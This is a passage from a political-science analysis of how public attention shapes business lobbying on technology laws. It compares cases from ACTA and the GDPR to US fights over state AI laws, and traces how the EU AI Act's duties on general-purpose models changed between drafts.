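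The balanced statement may better reflect what happens after a campaign starts a debate. Companies and their allies reply, and the public hears that AI could bring both new jobs and unemployment. If hearing both sides makes undecided people less willing to act, business can benefit just by making AI's effects seem uncertain, even if it doesn't win the argument.

A simpler explanation is that every statement ended with a politician's promise to deal with the issue, which may have made some readers feel less need for a petition. A news report that a government was about to weaken a rule would give them the opposite impression. The experiment included neither such a report nor a statement without a promise, so it cannot separate the effect of the economic argument from the effect of the reassurance.

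Willingness to sign fell by about five points in the United States with both the optimistic and the balanced statement, but the falls were smaller and not statistically significant in Germany or Italy alone. These differences between countries could be due to chance. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by almost seven points. This result is weak evidence because the researchers examined many groups, but a party might find it interesting because older people vote at high rates.

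Saying yes to a petition in a survey is a weak form of political action. Only about 3% of participants actually signed on Change.org, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read. When they resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Reading three paragraphs once is a poor substitute for months of news, in which people hear the same argument from friends, newspapers and parties.

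The contrast with the bank studies suggests that the kind of message matters. A bank scandal has a named company, a past wrong and often a victim, while the AI statements offered forecasts about the whole economy. In a 2026 interview with Matt Grossmann, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper and Lee argue that corporate scandals can mobilise the public against powerful companies even when politics is polarised. An AI scandal might do the same. However, *Banklash* measured support for regulation rather than willingness to act, and the pessimistic AI statement also raised support for regulation.

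In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues argue that politicians' ability to use AI as an issue depends on voters' beliefs about whom it harms. They surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that a significant share saw AI as a threat that harms consumers and replaces workers. But Battiston and colleagues cite another study by the same team, in which promises to protect workers from automation won candidates less support than promises to protect them from offshoring. Voters can blame offshoring on a company that moved a factory or a government that signed a trade deal, but it is harder to say who is responsible for a technology.

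*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a European think tank's report with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, tested messages about several AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, performed worst in every demographic group. This ranking does not show that even the best message works better than no message, and in Battiston and colleagues' experiment a warning about jobs did not. The ranking also suggests that public pressure for the AI Act's duties on systemic-risk models may be hard to build, because those duties deal mainly with large-scale dangers rather than employment.

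American opinion has also moved since the 2024 fieldwork. City Journal, an American opinion magazine, reports that about seven in ten Americans now oppose an AI data centre in their area, and that opposition has risen by more than 30 points in less than a year. A data centre has a fixed location, so the people who live near it know whom to complain to. AI can evidently become a noisy issue without a politician's speech, but residents who object to a data centre may have no view on how its owner should test AI models.

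## Comparing technology laws that drew public attention with those that did not

An experiment can show how people react to one article, but a fight over a technology law can last for years as companies, campaigners and politicians respond to one another. Several such fights are well documented, and they are easiest to compare on four points: what the companies wanted, how closely the public followed the issue, whether business was united, and what happened to the law.

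### Street protests against the ACTA treaty

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was an international treaty to enforce copyrights, trademarks and patents more strictly, on products from music files to fake handbags. Dür and Mateo's *Interest Group Influence in International Governance* reports that 31 countries and the EU signed it in 2011 and 2012. Many business associations wanted it, including the main federation of German industry. A few citizen groups opposed it, and Dür and Mateo (2014) call their eventual victory puzzling because the groups had so little money and staff.

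The largest protests against ACTA began in Poland. Open Society Foundations' *ACTA, European Realpolitik, and Polish Society* describes five weeks of demonstrations across the country from 20 January 2012, while hundreds of thousands of people joined groups against the treaty on social networks. Rowlands, in *Support for ACTA wanes following mass protests*, reports that the backlash forced the European Commission to refer the treaty to the EU's highest court. The European Parliament rejected ACTA in July by 478 votes to 39, without waiting for the court to rule.

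Closed negotiations usually help business, but in the case of ACTA they gave opponents an argument against the treaty. Fortune's *How social media killed ACTA* (2012) attributes the outcry mainly to the initial secrecy of the talks and the vagueness of the text. People who could not tell what the treaty would allow had reason to fear the worst.

Farrand (2015) compares ACTA with three disputed EU copyright laws that passed, and attributes ACTA's rejection to higher salience and active citizens. The comparison is useful because all four cases concern the same policy field, and because the European Parliament had fully supported ACTA two years before rejecting it. But the opponents had also become better organised. James Losey's study, summarised in *ACTA und EU-Zivilgesellschaft*, describes a small core of civil society groups that campaigned against a treaty most people had expected to pass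 easily. Pirate Parties, which campaigned for looser copyright rules, had won seats in Sweden and Germany. *Enforcement vs. access* treats their success as a sign that copyright could now influence voters.

The protests might also have achieved less without allies in the Parliament. According to Crespy and Parks, members who opposed ACTA were already building coalitions with digital rights groups, and the demonstrations then let them win over other members.

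### Data protection before and after Snowden

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a better test, because public attention rose sharply while the Parliament was working on the law. Under the Commission's January 2012 proposal, companies would need explicit consent to collect personal data and could face fines of up to 2% of their worldwide income. In *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, Rossi (2018) uses Culpepper's theory to explain what happened next.

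The industry group DigitalEurope warned of "useless paper trails". The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU wanted changes "to make sure Europe remains a desirable place to do business," which Rossi reads as an open threat to invest elsewhere. Companies also hired people who knew Brussels well. Erika Mann, who led Facebook's team, had been a member of the European Parliament for 15 years and had founded a forum where members met internet companies.

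According to Rossi, the lobbying was working. In early June 2013, the EU's justice commissioner was still pleading with legislators not to let protection fall below the level of the existing 1995 law. The next day, newspapers published the first documents from Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor, about the agency's access to data held by American internet companies.

Rossi counted articles about internet privacy in leading newspapers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and found that coverage tripled. In March 2014 the Parliament adopted a text that privacy advocates liked, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. The final law of 2016 set the maximum at 4%, twice the Commission's original figure, even though governments and the Parliament settled it in closed talks more than two years after the first leaks.

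This is the best evidence for Culpepper's claim among the cases here, because the companies, the Parliament and the proposal were the same before and after the leaks. But Rossi counted articles about internet privacy in general, and many were about government spying. Few readers can have known the GDPR's rules on consent. Coverage of a related subject can apparently be enough to weaken business influence, if politicians think voters will connect the two.

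Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, argue more narrowly that high public attention weakens foreign companies in particular. EU institutions worry about their legitimacy when the public is watching, so they give more of a say to civil society groups, which can draw attention to the foreign companies' lobbying. *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, an earlier abstract of the same research, says that expertise, money and political connections then become liabilities. The researchers compared leaked position papers from business groups with five main parts of the GDPR, and the results supported their argument. If they are right, the GDPR is weaker evidence of how a French or German company would do under the same scrutiny.

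Businesses were also divided. Banks and retailers faced particular costs from the GDPR, while some European firms could benefit if the rules cost their foreign rivals more. Privacy advocates already had a strong position inside the Commission before 2012, which helps explain why the first proposal was so strict. Snowden's leaks later rescued the law, which had already been drafted.

In *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Lee use the GDPR to show how scandals can defeat lobbying. The review in Prospect explains their idea of "latent opinion", a view that people hold without acting on it. A scandal turns this opinion into outrage, and for a while legislators are too embarrassed to block reform on the companies' behalf. The GDPR is an unusual example because the main culprit in the scandal in this case, the Snowden affair, was a government agency.

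### The ePrivacy regulation, which few people followed

In January 2017 the Commission proposed a companion law, the ePrivacy regulation. It would have replaced a 2002 directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications, extended the rules from telephone companies to services such as WhatsApp, and set new limits on tracking people online. Telecoms companies, publishers and advertisers objected to parts of it.

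The Parliament adopted a strict position that October. National governments took until February 2021 to agree on theirs, and the trilogue that followed never reached a deal. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Hardly anyone can have followed the eight-year negotiation over the law behind cookie banners, though almost everyone who uses the internet in Europe has clicked on one.

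This looks like quiet politics because the subject was close to the GDPR's, many of the same companies were involved, and the proposal failed without any politician having to vote against privacy. Lobbying and disagreement among governments both contributed to the delay. Several governments wanted telecoms companies to keep communications records for the police, but they disagreed about how far the law should allow it.

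The companies also did not get everything they wanted, because the 2002 directive stayed in force, including its rule that websites need consent for most cookies. By Dür and colleagues' measure, which compares the outcome with what would have happened without a new law, nobody gained or lost anything. The Parliament's strict position also does not fit well with a simple version of Culpepper's theory, because its members backed privacy advocates over business under little public pressure.

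### California's privacy law

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had built profiles of voters from Facebook data obtained by deceit. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress within weeks. By June, according to AEI's *Cambridge Analytica a Redux*, California had passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in the United States, and lawmakers had cited the scandal in its text as a reason.

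Congress held hearings on the same scandal but passed no comparable law, so public attention alone does not explain California's law. The state lets citizens put a proposed law to a popular vote, and Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, began working on a privacy measure before the scandal. The privacy blogger Dissent (2018), in *Bankroller of California Privacy Law Warns Industry Will Gut It*, quotes the reporter Ellen Huet's estimate that Mactaggart spent two years and more than $3 million on the effort. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Picking Up the Mop* says Mactaggart "rode that wave of public anger" to collect over 600,000 signatures.

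Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a privacy law before the ballot deadline. Technology companies disliked both options, but legislators can amend an ordinary law much more easily than one that voters have approved. The legislature passed the bill within about a week, with no votes against it. The scandal meant the companies would probably lose at the polls, and the deadline forced everyone to act while people were still angry.

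The companies still had two years to weaken the law before it took effect in 2020, and Mactaggart expected to spend most of that time defending it. The book chapter *Data War* describes the law as more limited than the GDPR, but adds that Californians voted in 2020 to expand it. In most American states, and at the federal level, campaigners cannot ask voters to strengthen a law in this way. That may partly explain why the record of scandals leading to policy change is "mixed, especially in the US," as Grossmann puts it in introducing the interview with Culpepper and Lee.

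### When the public takes a company's side

California voters also gave technology companies one of their clearest public victories. A 2019 state law would have made many drivers for Uber and similar services employees, with rights to a minimum wage and sick pay. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies wrote an exemption for themselves, Proposition 22, and put it on the ballot in November 2020. They spent about $200 million on the campaign, far more than the opposing unions, and sent messages to customers and drivers through their apps. About 59% of voters supported the exemption.

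Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call this kind of influence platform power. A company has it when large numbers of people get goods, services or information on its terms. Policymakers defer to such companies, which Culpepper and Thelen attribute mainly to consumer loyalty. In Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California*, Thelen explains that these companies mobilise their users, an advantage well beyond lobbying and campaign contributions. The German banks that campaigned against capital requirements first had to persuade small firms that the rules would hurt them. Uber's customers could see for themselves that rides might cost more, and Uber could contact them without going through a newspaper.

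That loyalty does not always protect a company from regulation. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap the number of Uber cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed customers how long they might have to wait under a cap, and the city dropped the plan. In 2018, after several taxi drivers had killed themselves and traffic had grown worse, the city council imposed a cap. Uber still had its customers, but the debate was now about drivers' lives and crowded streets as well as waiting times.

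The American protests of January 2012 also helped technology companies. Two bills in Congress, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), would have let courts order search engines and payment companies to cut off foreign websites that offered pirated material. Film studios and record companies wanted the bills, while Google and Facebook opposed them. On 18 January the English-language Wikipedia closed for a day in protest, and Google covered its logo with a black bar and gathered about 7 million petition signatures. Two days later, the bills' leading supporters in Congress postponed them indefinitely.

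This was a defeat for copyright owners but a victory for technology companies. Volunteers and digital rights groups had campaigned for months before the large websites joined in, so Google did not create the opposition, but few other protesters could reach as many people. Because there were rich companies on both sides, the case provides little evidence about whether public attention weakens business as a whole.

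### The American fight over state AI laws

AI companies in the United States would mostly prefer one set of light national rules to 50 sets of state rules. In *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Brown and O'Brien (2025) quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the Senate it was hard to imagine how to comply with 50 sets of rules. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the ban passed the House. A later version made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving federal money for broadband.

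The Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in an overnight session on 1 July 2025, but the decision was closer than the count suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort for the ban, had agreed a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn. It would have shortened the ban to five years and protected some state laws, including a Tennessee law, backed by the country music industry, against copying an artist's voice with AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole ban. Once it was clear that the ban would fail, Cruz voted against it too. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive.

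It would be hard to show that voters' attention decided this vote, since the ban was a short passage in an enormous tax bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side, lists as opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Many of these officials would have lost powers under the ban. Parents whose children had died after harm online also wrote to Congress, and their stories were much easier to follow than a dispute about federal and state powers. The industry lost mainly because it faced well-organised opponents in both parties.

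### Later attempts, and where the law stands

After that defeat, most attempts to override state laws came from the executive branch, which can act without a public vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes them. In December 2025, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cutting off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws in this way.

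Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Legislators may have feared the lawsuits, or they may have decided that the original law was unworkable. In either case, the industry gained more in Colorado than it had in the Senate, on a bill that probably few people outside the state have heard of.

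Congress has moved towards a compromise. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June 2026 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. By contrast, the "floor preemption" that Trahan proposed on 19 November would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

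At the end of November 2026, Congress had still not passed a law to override state laws. Democrats won both chambers that month, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), and they take control in January. Much now depends on who decides whether a state's law is "more protective", a question that is unlikely to appear in campaign adverts.

### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

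The industry also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $79 million on races for 68 seats. The money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light rules and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has support from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

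The two networks spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's AI safety law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share the group's views.

The networks then became much less visible. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. That could be a retreat, but it is also a sensible way to gain access to people who will be in Congress when the next bill arrives.

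The industry lost when it took a public risk. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

These results do not show that AI decided the election. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, and another in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Yet technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising. Campaigns evidently thought the issue could win votes when they linked it to electricity bills, jobs or corruption.

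Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of rapid AI adoption. That number means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If most did, the losers may simply have been in competitive districts in a bad year for their party.

### Which cases fit the claim

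| | What the companies wanted | Public attention | Was business united? | Result | Fit with Culpepper's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ACTA, 2012** | Approval of the treaty | High | Mostly | Parliament rejected it | Good |
| **GDPR, 2012–2016** | Lighter duties | Low, then high | No | Stricter law after attention rose | Good |
| **ePrivacy, 2017–2025** | No stricter rules | Low | Mostly, but for different reasons | Commission withdrew it | Partial: governments also disagreed |
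| **California privacy, 2018** | No law, or one that was easy to amend | High | Mostly | Law passed, with room to amend it | Partial: the ballot deadline also mattered |
| **Uber in California, 2020** | Exemption from employment law | High | Yes, among app companies | Voters approved it | Poor |
| **SOPA and PIPA, 2012** | Studios for, internet companies against | High | No | Congress shelved both bills | No clear test |
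| **Ban on state AI laws, 2025** | A ban | Probably low among voters | Mostly, but not the music industry | Senate removed it | Poor |
| **Colorado's AI law, 2026** | Lighter duties | Probably low | Unclear | State weakened the law | Good, but lawsuits also mattered |

The two cases that fit the theory poorly have different explanations. Uber won despite public attention because most voters agreed with it. In the Senate, officials and interest groups had their own reasons to fight the ban, whether or not voters were paying attention. The ban's defeat counts only against the crude version of the theory, in which low public attention is enough for business to win.

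Counting the cases that fit the theory would be misleading, because scholars did not choose the cases at random. They wrote about ACTA and the GDPR because the results were surprising. Even if public attention usually made no difference, business would still suffer a few famous defeats, and a list of those defeats would look like strong support for the theory.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive made large platforms responsible for copyrighted material that their users upload. More than 5 million people signed a petition against it, and tens of thousands marched in German cities. Three days after the largest marches, the Parliament passed the directive by 348 votes to 274, as record companies and publishers wanted. A comparison that includes ACTA but omits this directive makes street protest look far more effective than one that includes both. Google had opposed the directive, so there were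 businesses on both sides, but that was also true of SOPA.

The cases are not fully independent either. Poland's protests against ACTA began on the day American legislators gave up on SOPA and PIPA, and many of the protesters had just watched that campaign succeed. Counting the Polish and American campaigns as separate confirmations gives too much weight to one wave of activism.

Filling in the table also requires judgement. A researcher who already knows that the Senate voted 99 to 1 may call the issue salient and cite the governors' letter as proof, but could have called it an obscure clause in a tax bill if the vote had gone the other way. Rossi's newspaper counts are less prone to this problem because they come from a fixed set of search terms and show when coverage rose. A fairer comparison would take every technology law from one legislature over a set period and measure attention to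 each before looking at who won.

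## The drafts: how the duties on general-purpose AI models changed, 2021 to 2024

The final AI Act is stricter on general-purpose models than the Commission's first proposal but more lenient than the text the European Parliament adopted two years later. Whether the rules were "weakened" therefore depends on which earlier text they are compared with. The two tables compare eight versions, including a non-paper, an informal document that governments circulate during negotiations.

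| | Models covered | Risk assessment | Outside testing | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commission proposal, April 2021** | None as such | None | None | None |
| **Slovenian draft, November 2021** | None, unless someone gives one a regulated use | None | None | None |
| **French draft, May 2022** | General-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses | Yes, under the high-risk rules | None | Technical file and instructions |
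| **Council position, December 2022** | The same kind of system, unless the provider excludes high-risk uses | Yes, once the Commission has adapted the high-risk rules | None | Technical file and instructions |
| **Parliament text, June 2023** | Every foundation model, including open-source ones | Yes | Independent experts suggested | Technical file, instructions and public registration |
| **Non-paper, November 2023** | Every foundation model, through codes of conduct | None in the law | None | "Model cards" |
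| **Political deal, December 2023** | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Most powerful models only | Optional | Technical file |
| **Final Act, 2024** | The same, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Systemic-risk models only | Optional for companies; the Commission can test models itself | Technical file and information for companies that build on the model |

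| | Copyright | Fundamental rights | Maximum fine (the higher figure applies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commission proposal** | None | None for models | None for models |
| **Slovenian draft** | None | None for models | None for models |
| **French draft** | None | Part of the high-risk rules | The Act's general fines |
| **Council position** | None | Part of the high-risk rules | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
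| **Parliament text** | Public summary of copyrighted training data, for generative models | Among the risks that every provider must reduce | €10 million or 2% |
| **Non-paper** | None reported | None reported | None at first |
| **Political deal** | Compliance with copyright law and a summary of training content | Only as part of systemic risk | €15 million or 3% |
| **Final Act** | Copyright policy and a public summary of all training content | Only as part of systemic risk | €15 million or 3% |

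### The drafts written before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal based companies' duties on the purpose for which they sold an AI system, so a company selling a language model for no particular purpose had none. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, came closest to a rule. It said suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that used them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows this wording beside the Parliament's later amendments.

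Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the chair writes the drafts. Slovenia's draft made the exemption explicit. A general-purpose system came under the law only if someone gave it a use that the law already regulated, and that person then took on the provider's duties. France's draft reversed this in spring 2022 by applying several of the requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and data governance, to general-purpose systems themselves.

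The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so officials had drafted it before most voters had heard of such systems. It extended the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might have a high-risk use. But the requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in a further legal act, and a provider could avoid them by excluding, in good faith, all high-risk uses in its instructions. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets this position beside the Commission's and the Parliament's texts, the other two versions under negotiation when the trilogue began. Governments had thus added duties for model-makers when public attention was very low, which the crude version of Culpepper's theory would not predict.

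### The Parliament's Article 28b

The Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The new Article 28b applied to every provider of a foundation model, whether they sold it, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence.

Each provider had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document any risks that remained. It had to check its training data for bias. The model had to reach "appropriate" levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how easily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity. Other duties covered energy use, quality management and instructions for the companies that built on the model. Providers of generative models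 also needed safeguards against illegal output and had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Article 28b would have required providers to register their data sources, computing power, test results and known risks in a public database, and to explain there why they could not reduce the risks that remained. Journalists and researchers could then have compared companies without asking a regulator for documents.

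The article's testing requirements were less demanding than this list suggests. It mentioned using independent experts as one possible method but did not require an outside audit. According to a recital, methods for third-party audits of foundation models were still under development. Words such as "appropriate" would also have left much to be decided in guidelines and technical standards, at a later stage that fewer people follow.

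Lawmakers regulated the models themselves because companies that build products on them cannot fix every problem. For example, a small firm that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model can test the app, but it cannot inspect or change the model's training data. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe the Parliament's aim as catching problems such as language bias early in development, whatever the model's final use. They draw on Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament.

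### The non-paper and the deal of December 2023

By the autumn, the Parliament's negotiators had already stopped proposing the same duties for every model. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, reports that the Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models only. These included adversarial testing before release, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and external audits afterwards. The talks deadlocked on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models.

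The three governments circulated their non-paper on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the law. TechInformed quotes their main argument, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such." On this view, a model that drafts both poems and medical advice is dangerous only in some of its uses, so the law should regulate those uses.

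Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits. An AI governance body would help write guidelines. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no penalties would apply at first. It also reports that the code would bind providers of every size, because the governments feared that customers would trust small European companies less if only the big, mostly American, providers had to follow it.

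The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) described the three governments as advocating "stringent control" of foundation models, while Bareis thought their plan was little more than a declaration of ethical principles. Bareis's description is more accurate, since a company that broke the code would at first have faced no fine. He also objected that the plan moved the cost of compliance from the largest AI companies to the thousands of businesses and public agencies that use their models.

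The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2023). Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues.

The claim that the non-paper produced the two-tier structure fails Collier's hoop test, because the Parliament and Spain had proposed tiers before the three governments circulated it. The non-paper could still help to explain why the final Act has no compulsory external audits and relies so much on codes. The same governments had objected to Spain's plan in the preceding weeks, so their influence may have begun before they circulated the non-paper. Meeting records are better evidence than drafts of who had lobbied them.

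### The two tiers in the final law

The final Act dropped the term "foundation model" and put all general-purpose models in one category with two levels. Every provider has the duties in Article 53:

- keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
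- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, as the chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows. Providers outside the EU must usually also appoint a representative there.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024) adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Providers may do the testing themselves. They can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and a provider that does not follow an approved code or a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The amendments of 2026 left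 Article 55 unchanged.

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but only if the risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. This is much narrower than the Parliament's "reasonably foreseeable risks".

Suppose a medium-sized model, below the systemic-risk level, tends to write weaker job references for women. The Parliament's text would have required its maker to look for such bias and reduce it, but the final Act does not. If a public employment agency uses the model to rank applicants, the high-risk rules apply to that system, and Article 27, in the version published by the Council of the EU, requires an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, says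 they postponed these duties for such uses by 16 months. If a manager just uses the model to write references, probably nobody has a duty under the Act to check for the bias.

### The 10^25 threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

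Researchers usually estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives six. A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, therefore needs

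6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5.6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.008 × 10^25

operations, just over the threshold. Halving either the model or the training text would put it well under.

Real models fall on both sides of the threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released that December, had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, although the model was among the best open models of its time. The rule of thumb can underestimate the legal total, because the Act also counts later training and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

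When negotiators agreed the threshold in December 2023, the Commission thought it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, and the total must be higher now. The tier has grown to include the main products of most leading developers, although the law has not changed. The loss of the Parliament's risk duties therefore matters less for the most powerful models than it first appeared to, and matters most for the many smaller ones.

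A model that reaches the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risks. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has a large number of business users. This power could cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, but only if officials decide to use it.

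The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. There is a reasonable technical case for a change, because the definition in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles and recitals, ties high-impact capabilities to those of the most advanced models, which keep improving while the threshold stays at 10^25. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt Llama 3.1 and many other models from Article 55, while lowering it would cover efficient models that now fall below it. Either change would have large consequences, but few voters would notice.

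The Parliament's text contained an early version of this idea. It defined "large training runs" as those above "a very high threshold" of computing resources, and required the AI Office to record and monitor them. But it did not exempt developers below the threshold from assessing risks.

### What "weakened" means

Most of Article 28b's duties to make a model safer disappeared or now apply to fewer companies, while several duties to disclose or report information grew.

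| Duty | Parliament text | Final Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assess and reduce risks** | All foundation models | Systemic risks of systemic-risk models | Narrowed |
| **Evaluate the model** | All | Systemic-risk models | Narrowed |
| **Cybersecurity** | All | Systemic-risk models | Narrowed |
| **Check training data for bias** | All | Describe any checks in the technical file | Narrowed |
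| **Energy use** | Reduce and measure it | Document it | Narrowed |
| **Predictability, interpretability and corrigibility** | All | No duty | Dropped |
| **Quality management system** | All | No duty | Dropped |
| **Public registration of models and their risks** | All | Public list of systemic-risk models only | Mostly dropped |
| **Safeguards against illegal output** | Generative models | No duty on the model | Dropped |
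| **Information for companies that build on the model** | All | All except most open-source models | Mostly kept |
| **Summary of training content** | Copyrighted material in generative models | All content, all models | Widened |
| **Copyright policy** | No separate duty | All | Added |
| **Incident reports** | No duty on models | Systemic-risk models | Added |

The changes to enforcement are harder to classify. The maximum fine for a model provider rose from 2% of worldwide turnover to 3%. The Parliament proposed an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, but left investigations to national authorities. The final law made the office part of the Commission, which is more exposed to political pressure, but also gave the Commission direct power to test models, order changes and take a model off the market. Providers now deal mainly with one powerful regulator instead of up to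 27, which they may or may not prefer.

The Commission's proposal contained none of these duties, so by Dür and colleagues' measure the final Act would be a defeat for a company that wanted no such duties. The comparison with the Council's position is less clear. For most models, the final duties are lighter than the high-risk requirements in that text, but providers cannot avoid them by adding a sentence to the instructions.

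In their non-paper, the three governments had asked for a code instead of legal duties, but they did not get what they wanted either. Under the final Act, a provider can decline to sign the code, but Article 55 still applies to its systemic-risk models and the Commission can still fine it.

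## The lobbying records: who asked for weaker model rules, and with what access

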